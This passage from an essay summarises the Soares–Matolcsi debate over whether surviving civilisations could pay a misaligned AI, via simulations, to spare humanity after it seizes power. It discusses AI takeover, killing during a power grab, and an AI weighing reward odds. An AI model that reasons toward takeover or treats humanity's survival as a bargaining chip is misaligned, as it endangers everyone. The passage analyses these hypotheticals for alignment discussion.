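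Soares also argued that the winners couldn't work out which civilisations had really existed, and would waste most of their efforts on ones that never had. Matolcsi proposed a bet on the dispute, with a panel of judges, and they tried to agree on the terms in private. Soares then withdrew the argument and called it "straightforwardly incorrect". The simulations need only be convincing, and the winners could even wait until a real civilisation nearby was about to lose to its AI.

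He didn't accept Matolcsi's general picture, though. He thinks that if the scheme works, it amounts to aliens buying people from the AI that defeated humanity, and that the aliens might as well make the offer openly. Some aliens would buy people out of a sense of reciprocity and many for purposes of their own, so he expects the result to be strange rather than nice. Matolcsi doesn't promise safety either. An AI might have goals that no decent simulator would reward, or might not take talk of simulators seriously. It might also kill a great many people while seizing power, because the risk of losing the race to another AI would matter more to it than a few planets.

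### Who would be in control

If the scheme did work, the people on the losing Earth would survive, but they wouldn't control the AI. The AI would spare them because its reward depends on sparing them, and the winners offer the reward because they expect the AI to respond. The winners also have superintelligent helpers who can check whether an AI has changed its own code, which people guarding a boxed AI can't do. This resembles Nesov's suggestion that a stronger party may play the game on a weaker player's behalf, as a person who writes "Defect" on a sheet of paper plays for the sheet.

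Matolcsi argues that people alive today deserve part of the credit for being saved. He reasons that if we would pay in a world where we won, our counterparts in such worlds probably do pay, and in that sense our decision helps to save us. Soares compares this to a child who sees a firefighter rescue a woman and says that she would do the same if she were that big and strong. He accepts that the two may decide in slightly similar ways, but gives the child almost none of the credit.

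The test that separated Carlsmith's twins from the smoking lesion applies here too. If we suppose that someone's deliberation leads her to pay, we can probably infer that a counterpart with the same genes and memories pays too, but we can infer almost nothing about a distant alien. Matolcsi makes a similar distinction, and accepts the comparison with the child if the rescuers come from a civilisation that split from ours long ago.

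The winners might also change their minds. Once they have won, giving planets away brings them nothing in their own world, so their position is like that of someone asked for $5 in counterfactual mugging. Matolcsi fears that after a million safe years he will no longer feel like giving up the planets, so he wants to commit himself now. A commenter replied that nothing he does today would be binding, and that an adult would ignore a childhood vow to spend any future fortune on comic books. Matolcsi agreed that he can't bind his future self, but thought that an adult would usually keep a solemn childhood vow to spend a hundred-millionth of a later fortune on action figures. Another participant argued that the deal could still work, because a young AI wouldn't know whether the winners would keep their promise and would put the chance at one half. At those odds, a promise of ten planets is worth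 five on average, and sparing the Earth is worthwhile if the chance of being in a simulation is above one in six.

A person today can still write down what she would be willing to trade for. Matolcsi says he published his post mainly to give an AI that reads it some evidence that civilisations like ours make such offers. But he has very little idea how an AI that doesn't yet exist would respond to it, so by Nesov's standard he is closer to the thief who doesn't know the safe's code.
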